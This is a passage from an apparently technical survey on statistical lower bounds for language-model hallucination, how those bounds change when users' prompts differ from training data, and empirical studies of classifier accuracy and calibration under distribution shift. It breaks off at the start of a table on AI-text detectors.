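At s = 1, the slope of this function is −p(A) + Σ μ(c) · a(c), which equals p̂(A) − p(A). Its absolute value is δ. If 70% of the model's responses but only 60% of training responses are above the threshold, the slope is 0.1, and lowering s slightly would reduce the loss. δ is therefore zero at a minimum of the loss if the model can represent this rescaling, which is a weak assumption for a large network. Anyone with the training data can also measure δ by comparing the share of training responses above the threshold with the share of the model's own samples above it.

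A low loss alone does not force a model to make errors. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise acts as an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss per document is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher than the ordinary model's, which is very little for a long document. Such a model is excluded because it is far from calibrated, and training could remove most of that extra loss simply by lowering the probability of "yay".

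### The singleton rate

To recover the result on facts seen once, Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to prompts with arbitrary answers. Each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible ones and independently of all other prompts. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so k is 2. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. Examples with the response "I don't know" do not count as answers. With probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model with

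err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The main step of the proof concerns prompts whose answers never appear in the training data. The model's probabilities for such a prompt cannot depend on the correct answer, so we can treat the answer as if it were picked after training. Suppose the classifier built from the model labels a share q of the possible dates valid. It then labels the correct date an error with probability 1 − q and a random wrong date valid with probability q. Correct and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the classifier's expected error on these prompts is ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½, whatever q is. Twice the IIV error is therefore at least about as large as the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

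For birthdays, K is 364 and 2/K is about half a percentage point. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 18.9% with a billion training examples. With a million examples it drops to 7.7%, because the third term is almost 12 percentage points, and with 100,000 examples it is below zero. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data, matches the rate of abstention in that data, and otherwise guesses uniformly. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most just under 20%.

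The errors fall on people whose birthday never appears in the training data. A model can memorise the birthdays that appear once, and these singletons serve only to estimate how often people with unseen birthdays will come up. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose that, of every 1,000 statements in the training data, 200 are about people mentioned once and 800 are about 80 people mentioned ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 71% of the people are singletons.

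### Errors that more data would not fix

IIV error can be high because the model lacks facts, but also because it cannot represent the difference between valid responses and errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second cause with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Their example has two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and two possible responses, "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" from either prompt, so it must give "her mind" the same probability, q, after both. Its error rate is then 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second. The average is ½ for any q, however much text the model was trained on.

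A version of the theorem for multiple-choice questions gives the same answer. If every prompt has exactly one valid response and at least C choices, then

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt,

where opt is the lowest IIV error that any model of the given type can reach at any threshold. There is no δ, so this bound applies to uncalibrated models too, and it works even with two choices. For the trigram model C is 2 and opt is ½, since any label that is right for one prompt is wrong for the other. The bound is therefore ½, which is exactly the model's error rate.

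More recent models seem to fail in similar ways. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, spells the word out letter by letter and counts one. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error more to the model than to the data. Counting letters is hard for these models partly because they read text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one word and does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the extra training behind it.

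Computational hardness can also cause errors. If a prompt asks a model to decrypt a message and the cipher is secure, no efficient classifier can tell the right decryption from a random one much better than chance. A calibrated model that can't break the cipher must then answer wrongly almost every time, unless it declines to answer.

### Models that escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers, say "I don't know" to all others, and never hallucinate. This is consistent with the theorem because such a program is badly miscalibrated. If every birthday question in the training data is followed by a date and the program always abstains, then δ is 1 and the bound is below zero. Post-training can move a model toward abstaining when it doesn't know the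 answer, although Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses.

A large δ doesn't mean that a model is accurate, however. Take a model that doesn't know a person's birthday and always gives the same wrong date, with complete certainty. The one date above its threshold is an error, so p̂(A) is 1, p(A) is 0 and δ is 1. Its IIV error is ½ + 1/728, and the theorem gives

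err ≥ 1 + 1/364 − 1/364 − 1 = 0.

The lower bound can be zero even when an overconfident model is wrong every time, so the theorem is uninformative for such models. This limits its use for chatbots, since post-training tends to make models less calibrated.

Several simplifications probably make the lower bound too low for real models. Real training data contain falsehoods, which models can repeat. The theorem also uses the same μ for training and for use, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the two differ. But Kalai and Vempala concede that the bound might be lower in the real world, for example if documents that state several related facts make hallucination less likely. The error rate is a crude measure for long responses, because a biography with one false date counts the same as an entirely invented one.

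### Innovation and empty bounds

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give a bound for the 2024 setting that does not need calibration. Instead of the missing mass they use the innovation rate, which is the probability that the model generates a statement absent from its training data. Let T be the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| the number of statements absent from the training data. With probability at least 1 − η,

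hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − T / (η · |U|)).

This requires only that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. At most T unseen statements are true, so each one has at most a T/|U| chance of being true. Whichever new statements the model generates, on average at most that share of them is true. If T/|U| is one in 10,000 and η is 1%, at least 99% of the model's new statements are false, with 99% confidence. The bound covers the overconfident model that always gives the same wrong date, as long as the date is new. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never generates anything outside its training data.

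Das and Srivastava also work out when the 2024 bound is empty, meaning that it gives a floor of zero or less. Regularity has two parts: unseen factoids are equally likely to be true, and they have the same expected probability. Without the second part, the 2024 bound subtracts T · (n + 1) / (η · |U|), which grows with the number of training documents. In the example above this is (n + 1)/100, so the bound is empty with 99 or more documents. The bound based on innovation has no such term, so a large enough corpus could not eliminate hallucination. With both parts of regularity, the 2024 bound subtracts only 2T / (η · |U|), or 2 percentage points in the example. It is still empty when the required failure probability η is below 2T/|U|. For that case, Das and Srivastava prove a weaker bound, the innovation rate divided by T + 1.

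They then convert their results back into bounds based on the missing mass, but the gain is mostly formal. The new lower bound is the missing mass divided by T + 1, minus miscalibration and a small correction. With a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, it is at most 0.00002%, so any larger miscalibration cancels it. The bound based on innovation is far more useful, because a developer can measure the innovation rate by comparing the model's output with the training data.

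All these results assume that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more plausible than another. If that were true of science, a model could almost never propose a correct new hypothesis. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. For every hallucination on the frontier, a model then makes between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries on average. If the probabilities run from 10% to 50%, the model averages between one discovery per nine hallucinations and one per hallucination. The share of facts seen once then limits discoveries as well as hallucinations, since both are statements absent from the training data.

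### Tests with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which *PNAS* published in 2026. Using n-gram models and larger language models, they counted the facts in the training data and separately varied miscalibration and the share of "monofacts", the 2024 paper's term for facts that appear exactly once. They varied the share of monofacts by drawing the training data from Pareto distributions of different shapes, in which a few facts are very common and many are rare. They varied miscalibration by keeping that share constant and giving part of the training sample extra weight. The model then gives those statements more probability than they have in the source, which lowers the theorem's bound on how often it must hallucinate. They report that the experiments support the theory.

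Das and Srivastava repeated the n-gram set-up and found identical innovation and hallucination rates, because every new statement was false. They then violated the assumptions by training n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews, with n from 2 to 7. They labeled about 900 generated texts by hand and also had four language models judge the output. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review. A text that fails this test is more likely to be nonsense than a plausible falsehood, so the experiment provides little evidence about hallucination in the usual sense.

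The test by Uzunoglu and colleagues is closer to current practice. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties and the elements it may contain. Here, a monofact was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example. They built training sets of 10,000 examples, with the share of monofacts ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Each was followed by 4,000 more examples with written-out reasoning and the same share of monofacts. They tested the model on unseen materials from the same snapshot of the same database, so there was no shift between training and use. As the share of monofacts rose, the model generated more formulas absent from its training data, both correct and incorrect.

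In a separate test on materials added to the database later, the number of discoveries rose with the share of monofacts after one training pass over the second-stage examples. After three or five passes, the model's calibration error rose with the share of monofacts, and the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration offsets the effect of monofacts. But it is indirect evidence for the bound on hallucination, because the test counted discoveries rather than false formulas.

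## What happens to the bounds when prompts shift

The 2024 bound does not involve prompts, and the 2025 bound assumes that users' prompts follow the training distribution, μ. The researchers who proved these bounds expect more errors when that assumption fails, but they only remark on this and have not proved it. The proof of the 2025 bound does show that the inequality holds for any distribution of prompts. After a shift, however, miscalibration may be large, and the singleton rate no longer estimates the relevant missing mass.

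### Remarks on unfamiliar prompts

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Kalai and Vempala observe that how much a model hallucinates depends heavily on which prompts it receives. At one extreme, every prompt is already a complete document, and a model that adds nothing to it never hallucinates. More generally, a prompt that contains the relevant facts can make hallucination unnecessary. At the other extreme, every user sends the one prompt on which the model does worst. Kalai and Vempala suggest the opening about the 15 Elves of San Salami as such a prompt, and say the hallucination rate would be "terrible" if it were the only one.

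The elves argument works against any model that has at least one bad prompt, so it describes the worst possible shift. The opposite extreme is closer to ordinary use, since people often paste in a document and ask for a summary. Models sometimes add facts that are not in the document, even when told to use only the document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for this, because a system that can check its claims against the document could filter out the false ones. They point to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes a larger reduction in these hallucinations than in those with no source document.

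In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as an additional cause of error, along with computational hardness and falsehoods in the training data. Their paragraph on shift gives the pound-of-feathers example but no theorem. They also suggest there that shift may contribute to the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK", although a poor model may be the greater factor. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the work for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they left this paragraph out of both the main text and the Methods. Both versions include a shorter remark that it is unrealistic to assume that the training data contain dialogues from the same prompt distribution, and that "even higher error rates may be expected when the assumption fails".

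No published theorem seems to address hallucination when the distribution of prompts changes. Das and Srivastava keep the prompt fixed. *No Free Lunch* (2024), which studies when a generative model can learn not to hallucinate, treats the model as a single distribution over outputs. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) comes closer. Its learner receives examples from an unknown formal language and must generate new strings from that language. The paper's results on prompts hold for every possible prompt, not just on average over some distribution, so they still hold when the frequency of each prompt changes. However, they assume that every prompt has infinitely many valid continuations, which excludes the elves example.

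### The same inequality for prompts in use

The proof of the 2025 theorem compares errors above and below a probability threshold, one prompt at a time, and then averages over μ. No step requires μ to be the distribution behind the training data. Replacing it with ν, the distribution of prompts in use, gives

err_ν ≥ 2 · err_iiv,ν − k/K − δ_ν.

This version follows directly from Kalai and colleagues' proof, though they do not state it. Each quantity is now defined over ν, the distribution of prompts in use. The Is-It-Valid (IIV) test draws its prompts from ν, and δ_ν is the gap between how often the model's responses to those prompts exceed the threshold and how often valid responses do.

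That gap is defined only if every prompt in use has a distribution of valid responses. The training distribution does not provide one for prompts where μ(c) is zero, but the proof works with any distribution that contains only valid responses, such as the answers of a perfectly informed expert. The inequality therefore also covers concept shift, because the expert's answers reflect changes since the training data were collected, such as Messi joining a new team.

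The constants k and K must also hold for every prompt in use. A single true-or-false question lowers K to 1 and makes the bound uninformative, however rare that question is. Applying the inequality to each type of prompt separately avoids this problem. If half of all prompts ask for birthdays, and the lower bound on the error rate for those prompts is 60%, the overall error rate is at least 30%, however well the model answers the other half.

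The proof also gives a slightly stronger bound than the theorem states. The theorem subtracts the absolute value of the gap, but the proof subtracts only the signed difference p̂_ν(A) − p_ν(A), where A is the set of responses above the threshold. When the model's own responses exceed the threshold less often than valid ones do, this difference is negative, so subtracting it raises the bound.

A contrived model shows how far the two bounds can differ. For every birthday, it gives the right date a probability just above the threshold of 1/364 and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong dates, so each falls just below the threshold. Comparing its probabilities with the threshold classifies every date correctly, but the model generates a wrong date 99.7% of the time. The published theorem gives a bound below zero because δ is 99.7%. The sharper inequality replaces δ with the overshoot, which is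 −99.7%, and gives a bound of 99.5%. A shift therefore weakens the sharper inequality through miscalibration only if it makes the model overconfident in this sense.

### Miscalibration after a shift

For a prompt c, let g(c) be the probability that the model's response exceeds the threshold minus the probability that a valid response does. Pretraining pushes the average of g over the training distribution μ, Σ μ(c) · g(c), towards zero, because that average is a slope of the training loss. Miscalibration in use is |Σ ν(c) · g(c)|, where ν is the distribution of prompts in use, and the training loss does not depend on ν.

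The average gap under μ can be zero because individual gaps cancel. Suppose half the training prompts are about medicine and half about sport, and the gap is +30 percentage points on every medical prompt and −30 on every sports prompt. Then δ is zero in training but 30 points at a service that receives only medical prompts. The error rate can at most double in this shift, because no prompt becomes more than twice as common, so a model with no errors in training would still have none at the medical service. No multiple of the training δ can bound δ there, because the training δ is zero.

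A limit based on the total variation distance does carry over, but it is twice as wide:

|δ_ν − δ_μ| ≤ 2 · TV(μ, ν).

The factor of 2 appears because a gap can range from −1 to 1, while an error probability ranges only from 0 to 1. Moving 1% of the prompts from a gap of −1 to a gap of 1 raises the average gap by two percentage points.

The limit can nearly be reached. Suppose a model gives a wrong date with complete certainty on half of the training prompts and behaves like the contrived model above on the other half. The gaps almost cancel, so δ is about 0.1%. If users send only prompts from the first half, the total variation distance is ½ and δ is 100%.

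A flexible model can do better than this. If it can adjust its high probabilities for medical prompts alone, the training loss is at a minimum only when the average gap on medical prompts is zero too. The same reasoning extends to any shift within the range of the training prompts. Suppose the model can multiply its high probabilities for each prompt by s raised to the power w(c), where w(c) is the density ratio, and then rescale. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss is

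Σ μ(c) · w(c) · g(c) = Σ ν(c) · g(c),

and the size of this slope is δ_ν. Training on μ alone would then remove the miscalibration under ν.

This resembles results on multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as overall. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) recounts a proof by Kim and colleagues that a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of functions defining the groups is rich enough that multiplying any of them by a density ratio gives another function in the collection. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a related guarantee for density ratios that the collection can approximate well. These results concern predictors of labels, not generators of text, but they depend on the same condition.

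The condition helps little with distant prompts, because prompts that are very rare under μ barely affect the loss. Real training uses a finite sample and stops well before it could correct errors that affect the loss so little. If μ gives a prompt no weight, the model's calibration there depends on luck or on how the model generalises.

It is also hard to measure δ_ν. Miao and Kearns point out that miscalibration depends on the true distribution, which is often unobserved in practice. Under μ, an auditor can use the training responses as a sample of valid ones. Under ν, the auditor can still run the model on users' prompts and count how often its responses exceed the threshold, but the comparison also requires valid responses to those prompts. Someone has to supply them, as with the correct answers needed for λ in the bound for classifiers.

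### A worked example

A genealogy service asks a language model for birthdays. Eighty percent of its questions are about people to whom μ gives no weight, and the model answers the other 20% correctly with complete certainty. Only the right date is valid, so k is 1 and K is 364.

For unfamiliar people, the model might assign the same probability to all 365 dates, or it might give the same date for everyone with complete certainty. We assume that this date is right for one unfamiliar person in 365.

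| | Even guesses | Always one date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate in use | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| IIV error in use | 40% | 40% |
| Miscalibration in use, δ_ν | 0% | 79.8% |
| Lower bound from the theorem | 79.7% | below zero |

When the model guesses evenly among dates, the classifier rejects every date for an unfamiliar person. Its IIV error on those people is ½, as in the earlier birthday example, so its overall IIV error is 40%. Both the model's responses and the valid responses exceed the threshold only for the 20% of people who are familiar, so δ_ν is zero. The bound is then 2 × 40% − 1/364, or 79.7%, almost exactly the true error rate.

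With the single date, the model's responses always exceed the threshold, whereas valid responses do so for only 20.2% of questions. The difference of 79.8 points cancels the rest of the bound. The two models have the same error rate and do not differ on the prompts that occurred in training. The pretraining loss is no lower for the first than for the second.

For questions with exactly one valid response, Kalai and colleagues' multiple-choice theorem avoids this problem, because it has no δ. Its proof also contains a result about each individual model. If there are at least C choices, there is always some threshold at which

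err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · err_iiv.

The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each response with exactly the probability the model gives it. The classifier then rejects the correct response as often as the model errs. On average, it accepts a random wrong response with probability at most err/(C − 1). Correct and wrong responses each make up half of the test, so the average IIV error is at most half the sum of these two rates, and rearranging gives the inequality. This argument does not depend on where the prompts come from either. At the genealogy service, the IIV error is 40% for both models at every threshold below 1. The bound is 2 × (364/365) × 40%, or 79.8%, which equals the error rate of both models.

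That theorem excludes abstention, since "I don't know" would be a second valid response. If abstention is allowed, a bound of this kind needs a term like δ. Suppose a third model replies "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person, while the expert who supplies the valid responses always gives the date. The IIV error is again 40% and δ_ν is 80%, nearly the same as for the model that always gives one date, but the third model makes no errors. A formula based only on IIV error and miscalibration therefore cannot distinguish a model that abstains from one that confidently makes up dates.

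For arbitrary facts, there is a more direct way to bound the error. If the answer to a prompt is equally likely to be any of R possibilities, and the training data carry no information about it, then any answer the model gives is right with a probability of at most 1/R. On average over the possible answers,

err_ν ≥ (share of prompts that are unseen and that the model answers) · (1 − 1/R).

"Unseen" here means that the training data do not contain the answer. The bound is then 79.8% for both models that guess and 0% for the one that abstains. It resembles Das and Srivastava's bound based on the innovation rate, since both depend on how often a model goes beyond its training data. It needs no measure of calibration, but it applies only if the missing answers are arbitrary. It does not apply to arithmetic, for example, because a model may get a sum right without having seen it.

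### Facts seen once in training and prompts in use

This last bound does not include the singleton rate, which estimates the missing mass under μ. After a shift, errors during use depend on the missing mass under ν, so the singleton rate is the wrong quantity to use.

At the genealogy service, the missing mass under ν is at least 80%, because no amount of data from μ would contain those people. The singleton rate could still be zero if everyone in the training data appears at least twice. Someone who looked only at the training data would then find no statistical reason for the model to make errors.

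For milder shifts, the two limits on classifier error also apply to missing mass, because missing mass is an average over prompts of quantities between 0 and 1. It can change by at most the total variation distance, and it can grow by at most a factor of the largest density ratio. If the density ratios are known, one can correct the estimate by adding up the density ratios of all singletons, rather than counting each singleton once, and dividing by the number of training examples. If singletons are on average four times as common in use as in training, a singleton rate of 20% becomes an estimated missing mass of about 80%. The correction misses prompts with no weight under μ, since they never become singletons.

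Someone with access to the corpus can take a simpler approach by sampling users' prompts and checking what share of them have answers in the corpus. This avoids the density ratios but requires recognising the same question in different words.

The guarantee of 99% confidence also needs changing. With a billion training examples, any prompt with a training probability above about three in 100 million would almost certainly have appeared with its answer. The proof uses this to show that each unseen prompt has little effect on the error rate, so lucky and unlucky guesses average out. In use, a question about one person not seen in training could make up a tenth of all prompts, perhaps because that person is in the news. The bound with ν in place of μ then still holds on average over the possible answers, but a lucky or unlucky guess on that one question can change the actual error rate substantially.

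Uzunoglu and colleagues observed how a shift affected this prediction in their experiment with chemical formulas. On unseen materials from the training snapshot, the model produced more formulas absent from training when the training set contained more monofacts (facts seen only once). On materials added to the database later, 98% to 99% of its formulas were absent from training, regardless of the number of monofacts. As the share of monofacts rose, correct new formulas replaced incorrect ones, so hallucination fell.

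They attribute this to distribution shift, since their theorem concerns the missing mass of the distribution that generated the training sample. To measure the shift, they compared how often each chemical element occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from the training sets was 0.1006 for the later materials, about 13 times the 0.0078 for the unseen materials from the same snapshot. Another, simpler reason for the high share is that the prompt lists the elements the material may contain, and 72.3% of the later materials contain a set of elements that never occurs in the training data. Any formula with exactly those elements is therefore new.

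### Shifts that lower error

Kalai and colleagues' remark that a change of prompts may bring higher error rates is plausible for unfamiliar prompts, but it is not true of distribution shift in general. If every prompt in use has some weight under μ, the identity for classifiers gives

err_ν − err_μ = Σ μ(c) · (w(c) − 1) · e(c),

where e(c) is the model's error rate on prompt c. Because the density ratio averages 1 over the training prompts, this sum is the covariance between the density ratio and the error rate. A shift raises error if the prompts that become more common tend to be the ones the model gets wrong, and lowers it if they tend to be the ones it gets right.

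If well-known people make up 80% of training prompts, a model that is always right about them and always wrong about everyone else has an error rate of 20% under μ. Its error rate would be 2% in a quiz app that asks about well-known people 98% of the time, and 90% for a local history society that asks about them 10% of the time. The singleton rate is the same in both cases because the training data haven't changed. If the singleton rate is 20%, it is close to a lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate for prompts from μ, but it is not a lower bound for the quiz app.

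In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate about most country capitals. These capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. If users switched from asking about obscure birthdays to asking about capitals, the distribution would shift a great deal, but the error rate would fall.

The remark is still a reasonable guess about OOD prompts, because training reduces error mainly where μ is large. A prompt that is rare under μ is less likely to have its answer in the training data, so the density ratio and the error rate will often rise together. However, we can't tell from the size of a shift alone whether the error rate will rise. The total variation distance between μ and ν is 0.18 for the quiz app and 0.70 for the history society, but a shift of 0.18 in the opposite direction to the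 quiz app's would have raised the error rate from 20% to 38%.

A prompt can be easy even if it has no weight under μ. The minutes of yesterday's meeting cannot have been in the training data, but a model can summarise them by copying facts from the prompt. This is an exception to Das and Srivastava's expectation that their conclusions would hold or become stronger in more realistic settings. Their assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails here, because a statement in the minutes is much more likely to be true than a random one. The model can therefore generate many new statements without hallucinating.

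### Prompts with no correct response in the training data

For some prompts, the training data do not determine what a correct response would be. Sometimes the answer exists but nobody recorded it, as with an unlisted birthday, and the theory can treat the date as an arbitrary fact. Other prompts ask for something that doesn't exist. The San Salami elves have no names, so no list of their names can be right.

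If the elves prompt has no valid responses, the theorem does not apply, because it requires a distribution of valid responses. It is also unnecessary, since every model's error rate on such a prompt is 100%. Under the 2025 framework, "I don't know" can instead count as valid, as it does for birthdays. The error rate is then the probability that the model gives any other response, which Kalai and Vempala expect to be high because retractions are rare in the training data.

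The lower bound can be almost useless here even if the model is calibrated. Suppose the model spreads nearly all its probability over a few thousand elvish-sounding lists of 15 names, a tiny fraction of the possible lists, and gives "I don't know" a probability of one in a million. The classifier correctly accepts "I don't know", because K is astronomically large and one in a million is still far above the threshold of 1/K. It also correctly rejects almost every randomly chosen list. The IIV error and δ are therefore both close to zero, and so is the bound, although the model invents names nearly every time. This happens because the IIV test draws its errors uniformly at random, so it hardly ever includes the ones this model makes.

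A prompt can seem to have no answer when it does have one. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, as the paper's opening figure gives "Production Guild of Great Britain". They suggest that a reliable assistant would have said it didn't know or asked for more context. That response would have been valid even if the letters had stood for nothing, so to avoid an error a model has to recognise that it lacks the answer, but it doesn't have to determine whether one exists.

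## Measurements of classifiers on shifted data

The bounds for classifiers limit how much a shift can raise the error rate but don't predict the actual increase, so researchers have to measure it. They usually run trained classifiers on data from a new source and compare the accuracy with that on familiar data. If accuracy falls, the new inputs may be unfamiliar to the classifiers, or they may just be harder. Only some experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

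### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured a shift they had tried to avoid. They recreated the test sets of two standard collections of labeled images, CIFAR-10 (2,000 new images) and ImageNet (10,000 new images), using the original image sources and labeling instructions. For ImageNet, crowd workers saw grids of 48 candidate photographs from Flickr and selected those that showed a given class of object.

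Published models from a decade of research all did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate.

Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images the measured accuracy is within about one point of the true value at 95% confidence. Researchers had tuned their models against the old test images for years, which could have inflated the old scores. If it had, later models, which followed more of this tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated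 every model's score by the same amount.

Their preferred explanation is that the two distributions differ slightly because of how people selected the images. If so, the total variation distance between them is at least about 0.12, since it can't be smaller than the change in a model's error rate. To test how much selection matters, they made three correctly labeled versions of the ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs. In the version used for the main results, an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When the average was 85%, accuracy was 3.2 points lower, and when it was 93%, accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

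Small differences in selection can therefore change accuracy by 14 points, but this doesn't prove that they caused the original drop. Workers selected the original images 71% of the time, slightly less often than the new ones, so by this measure the new test set should have been slightly easier. Recht and colleagues also report that training on part of the new test set did not improve accuracy enough to explain the drop. This suggests the new images are harder for these models, not just unfamiliar, although a test set provides few images to train on. On CIFAR-10, however, average human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images that were hardest for the models.

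### Accuracy on a line

A model's accuracy on the new images was almost a linear function of its accuracy on the old ones. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation t, then

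accuracy = Φ(z), with z = (s − m) / √(1 + t²).

A different test set changes m and t but not s, so the same linear function converts every classifier's old z to its new z. The real results fit a straight line better in z than in raw accuracy, although Recht and colleagues stress that this model is only an illustration.

Using z also changes which classifiers look robust. The best CIFAR-10 classifier lost 2.9 points, while one based on random features, an older method, lost 12.5 points, falling from 85.6% to 73.1%, but z fell by 0.45 for both. Under this statistical model, the new images were harder by the same amount for both classifiers, and the better one lost fewer points because fewer images were near the limit of its skill.

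*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data for many other datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The pattern held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), several earlier benchmark papers had reported it too. Miller and colleagues note that the correlations are more precise than existing theory would suggest. The theory's bounds allow two classifiers with the same training error to have very different errors in use, but in these experiments they seldom did.

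A developer who has tested several models on shifted data can therefore predict fairly well how the next one will do. But drawing the line requires correct labels for data from the new distribution, and the line doesn't show what makes that data harder.

Miller and colleagues found the correlation weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for a dataset of tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can become negative, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data. This can happen when the data are noisy and contain nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct answer. For example, if some legitimate emails in a training set are labeled "spam", a filter might fit them by using an incidental detail, such as an unusual font, which does little harm until the font becomes common. Sanyal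 and colleagues also prove a lower bound on error after a shift, which the general theory doesn't provide, but only for linear classifiers and under conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

### Confidence as inputs grow stranger

A classifier can lose accuracy and stay calibrated if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) therefore built a large benchmark that measures both accuracy and calibration under shift. They used it to compare existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, and knew of no earlier rigorous comparison on that scale.

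*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that guess is the share of each label in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the outputs would drift towards 10% for each. This differs from the theorem about ReLU networks, which suggests that confidence should rise far from the training data.

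Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with several kinds of network. They measured how strange the new inputs were by how easily a discriminator could tell them from the training inputs. The stranger the inputs, the closer the outputs were to the constant guess. Some of the networks predicted a number together with its uncertainty, and that uncertainty grew with the shift, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero. The evidence for text is weaker because it comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews, and Kang and colleagues amplified the shift by keeping only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. A model is often less confident about inputs it misclassifies, even without a shift.

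Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants. After training, the matrices respond mainly to a few directions that are common in the training data. Unusual inputs lie partly outside those directions, so their signal weakens in the later layers and the constants largely determine the output. The researchers calculated what a network would output with no signal in a late layer, and the result was close to the best constant guess.

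This is compatible with the theorem, because the drift and the theorem concern inputs of different sizes. The drift occurs when an input has an ordinary size but an unfamiliar direction, which makes its signal weak, so the constants mostly determine the output. The theorem scales the input up without limit, so even a weak signal eventually outweighs the constants. Kang and colleagues used images such as sketches, rotated digits and noisy photographs, which are unfamiliar but not greatly scaled up, and their theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited size.

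The drift toward the constant guess doesn't always happen, even at ordinary sizes. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs further from the constant guess. Speckled noise had the same effect on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

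With ten equally common classes, a network that drifts to the constant guess is right only 10% of the time, although it is well calibrated as long as the classes remain equally common. Whether the drift makes a system safer depends on what its developers trained it to predict. In one experiment, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. One network learned to predict the score of each action. Without information from the image, naming any of the ten classes has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is the better choice under the constant guess. This network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training, and it scored much worse on the shifted images.

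### Detectors of AI-written text

Text classifiers can lose far more accuracy than the image models did on the new ImageNet test. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to distinguish human from machine writing, training a separate detector on each of four benchmarks. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains student theses and paper abstracts, and MAGE and MIRAGE mix several kinds of text. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each detector detected at a false alarm rate of 1% on human-written texts.

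| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
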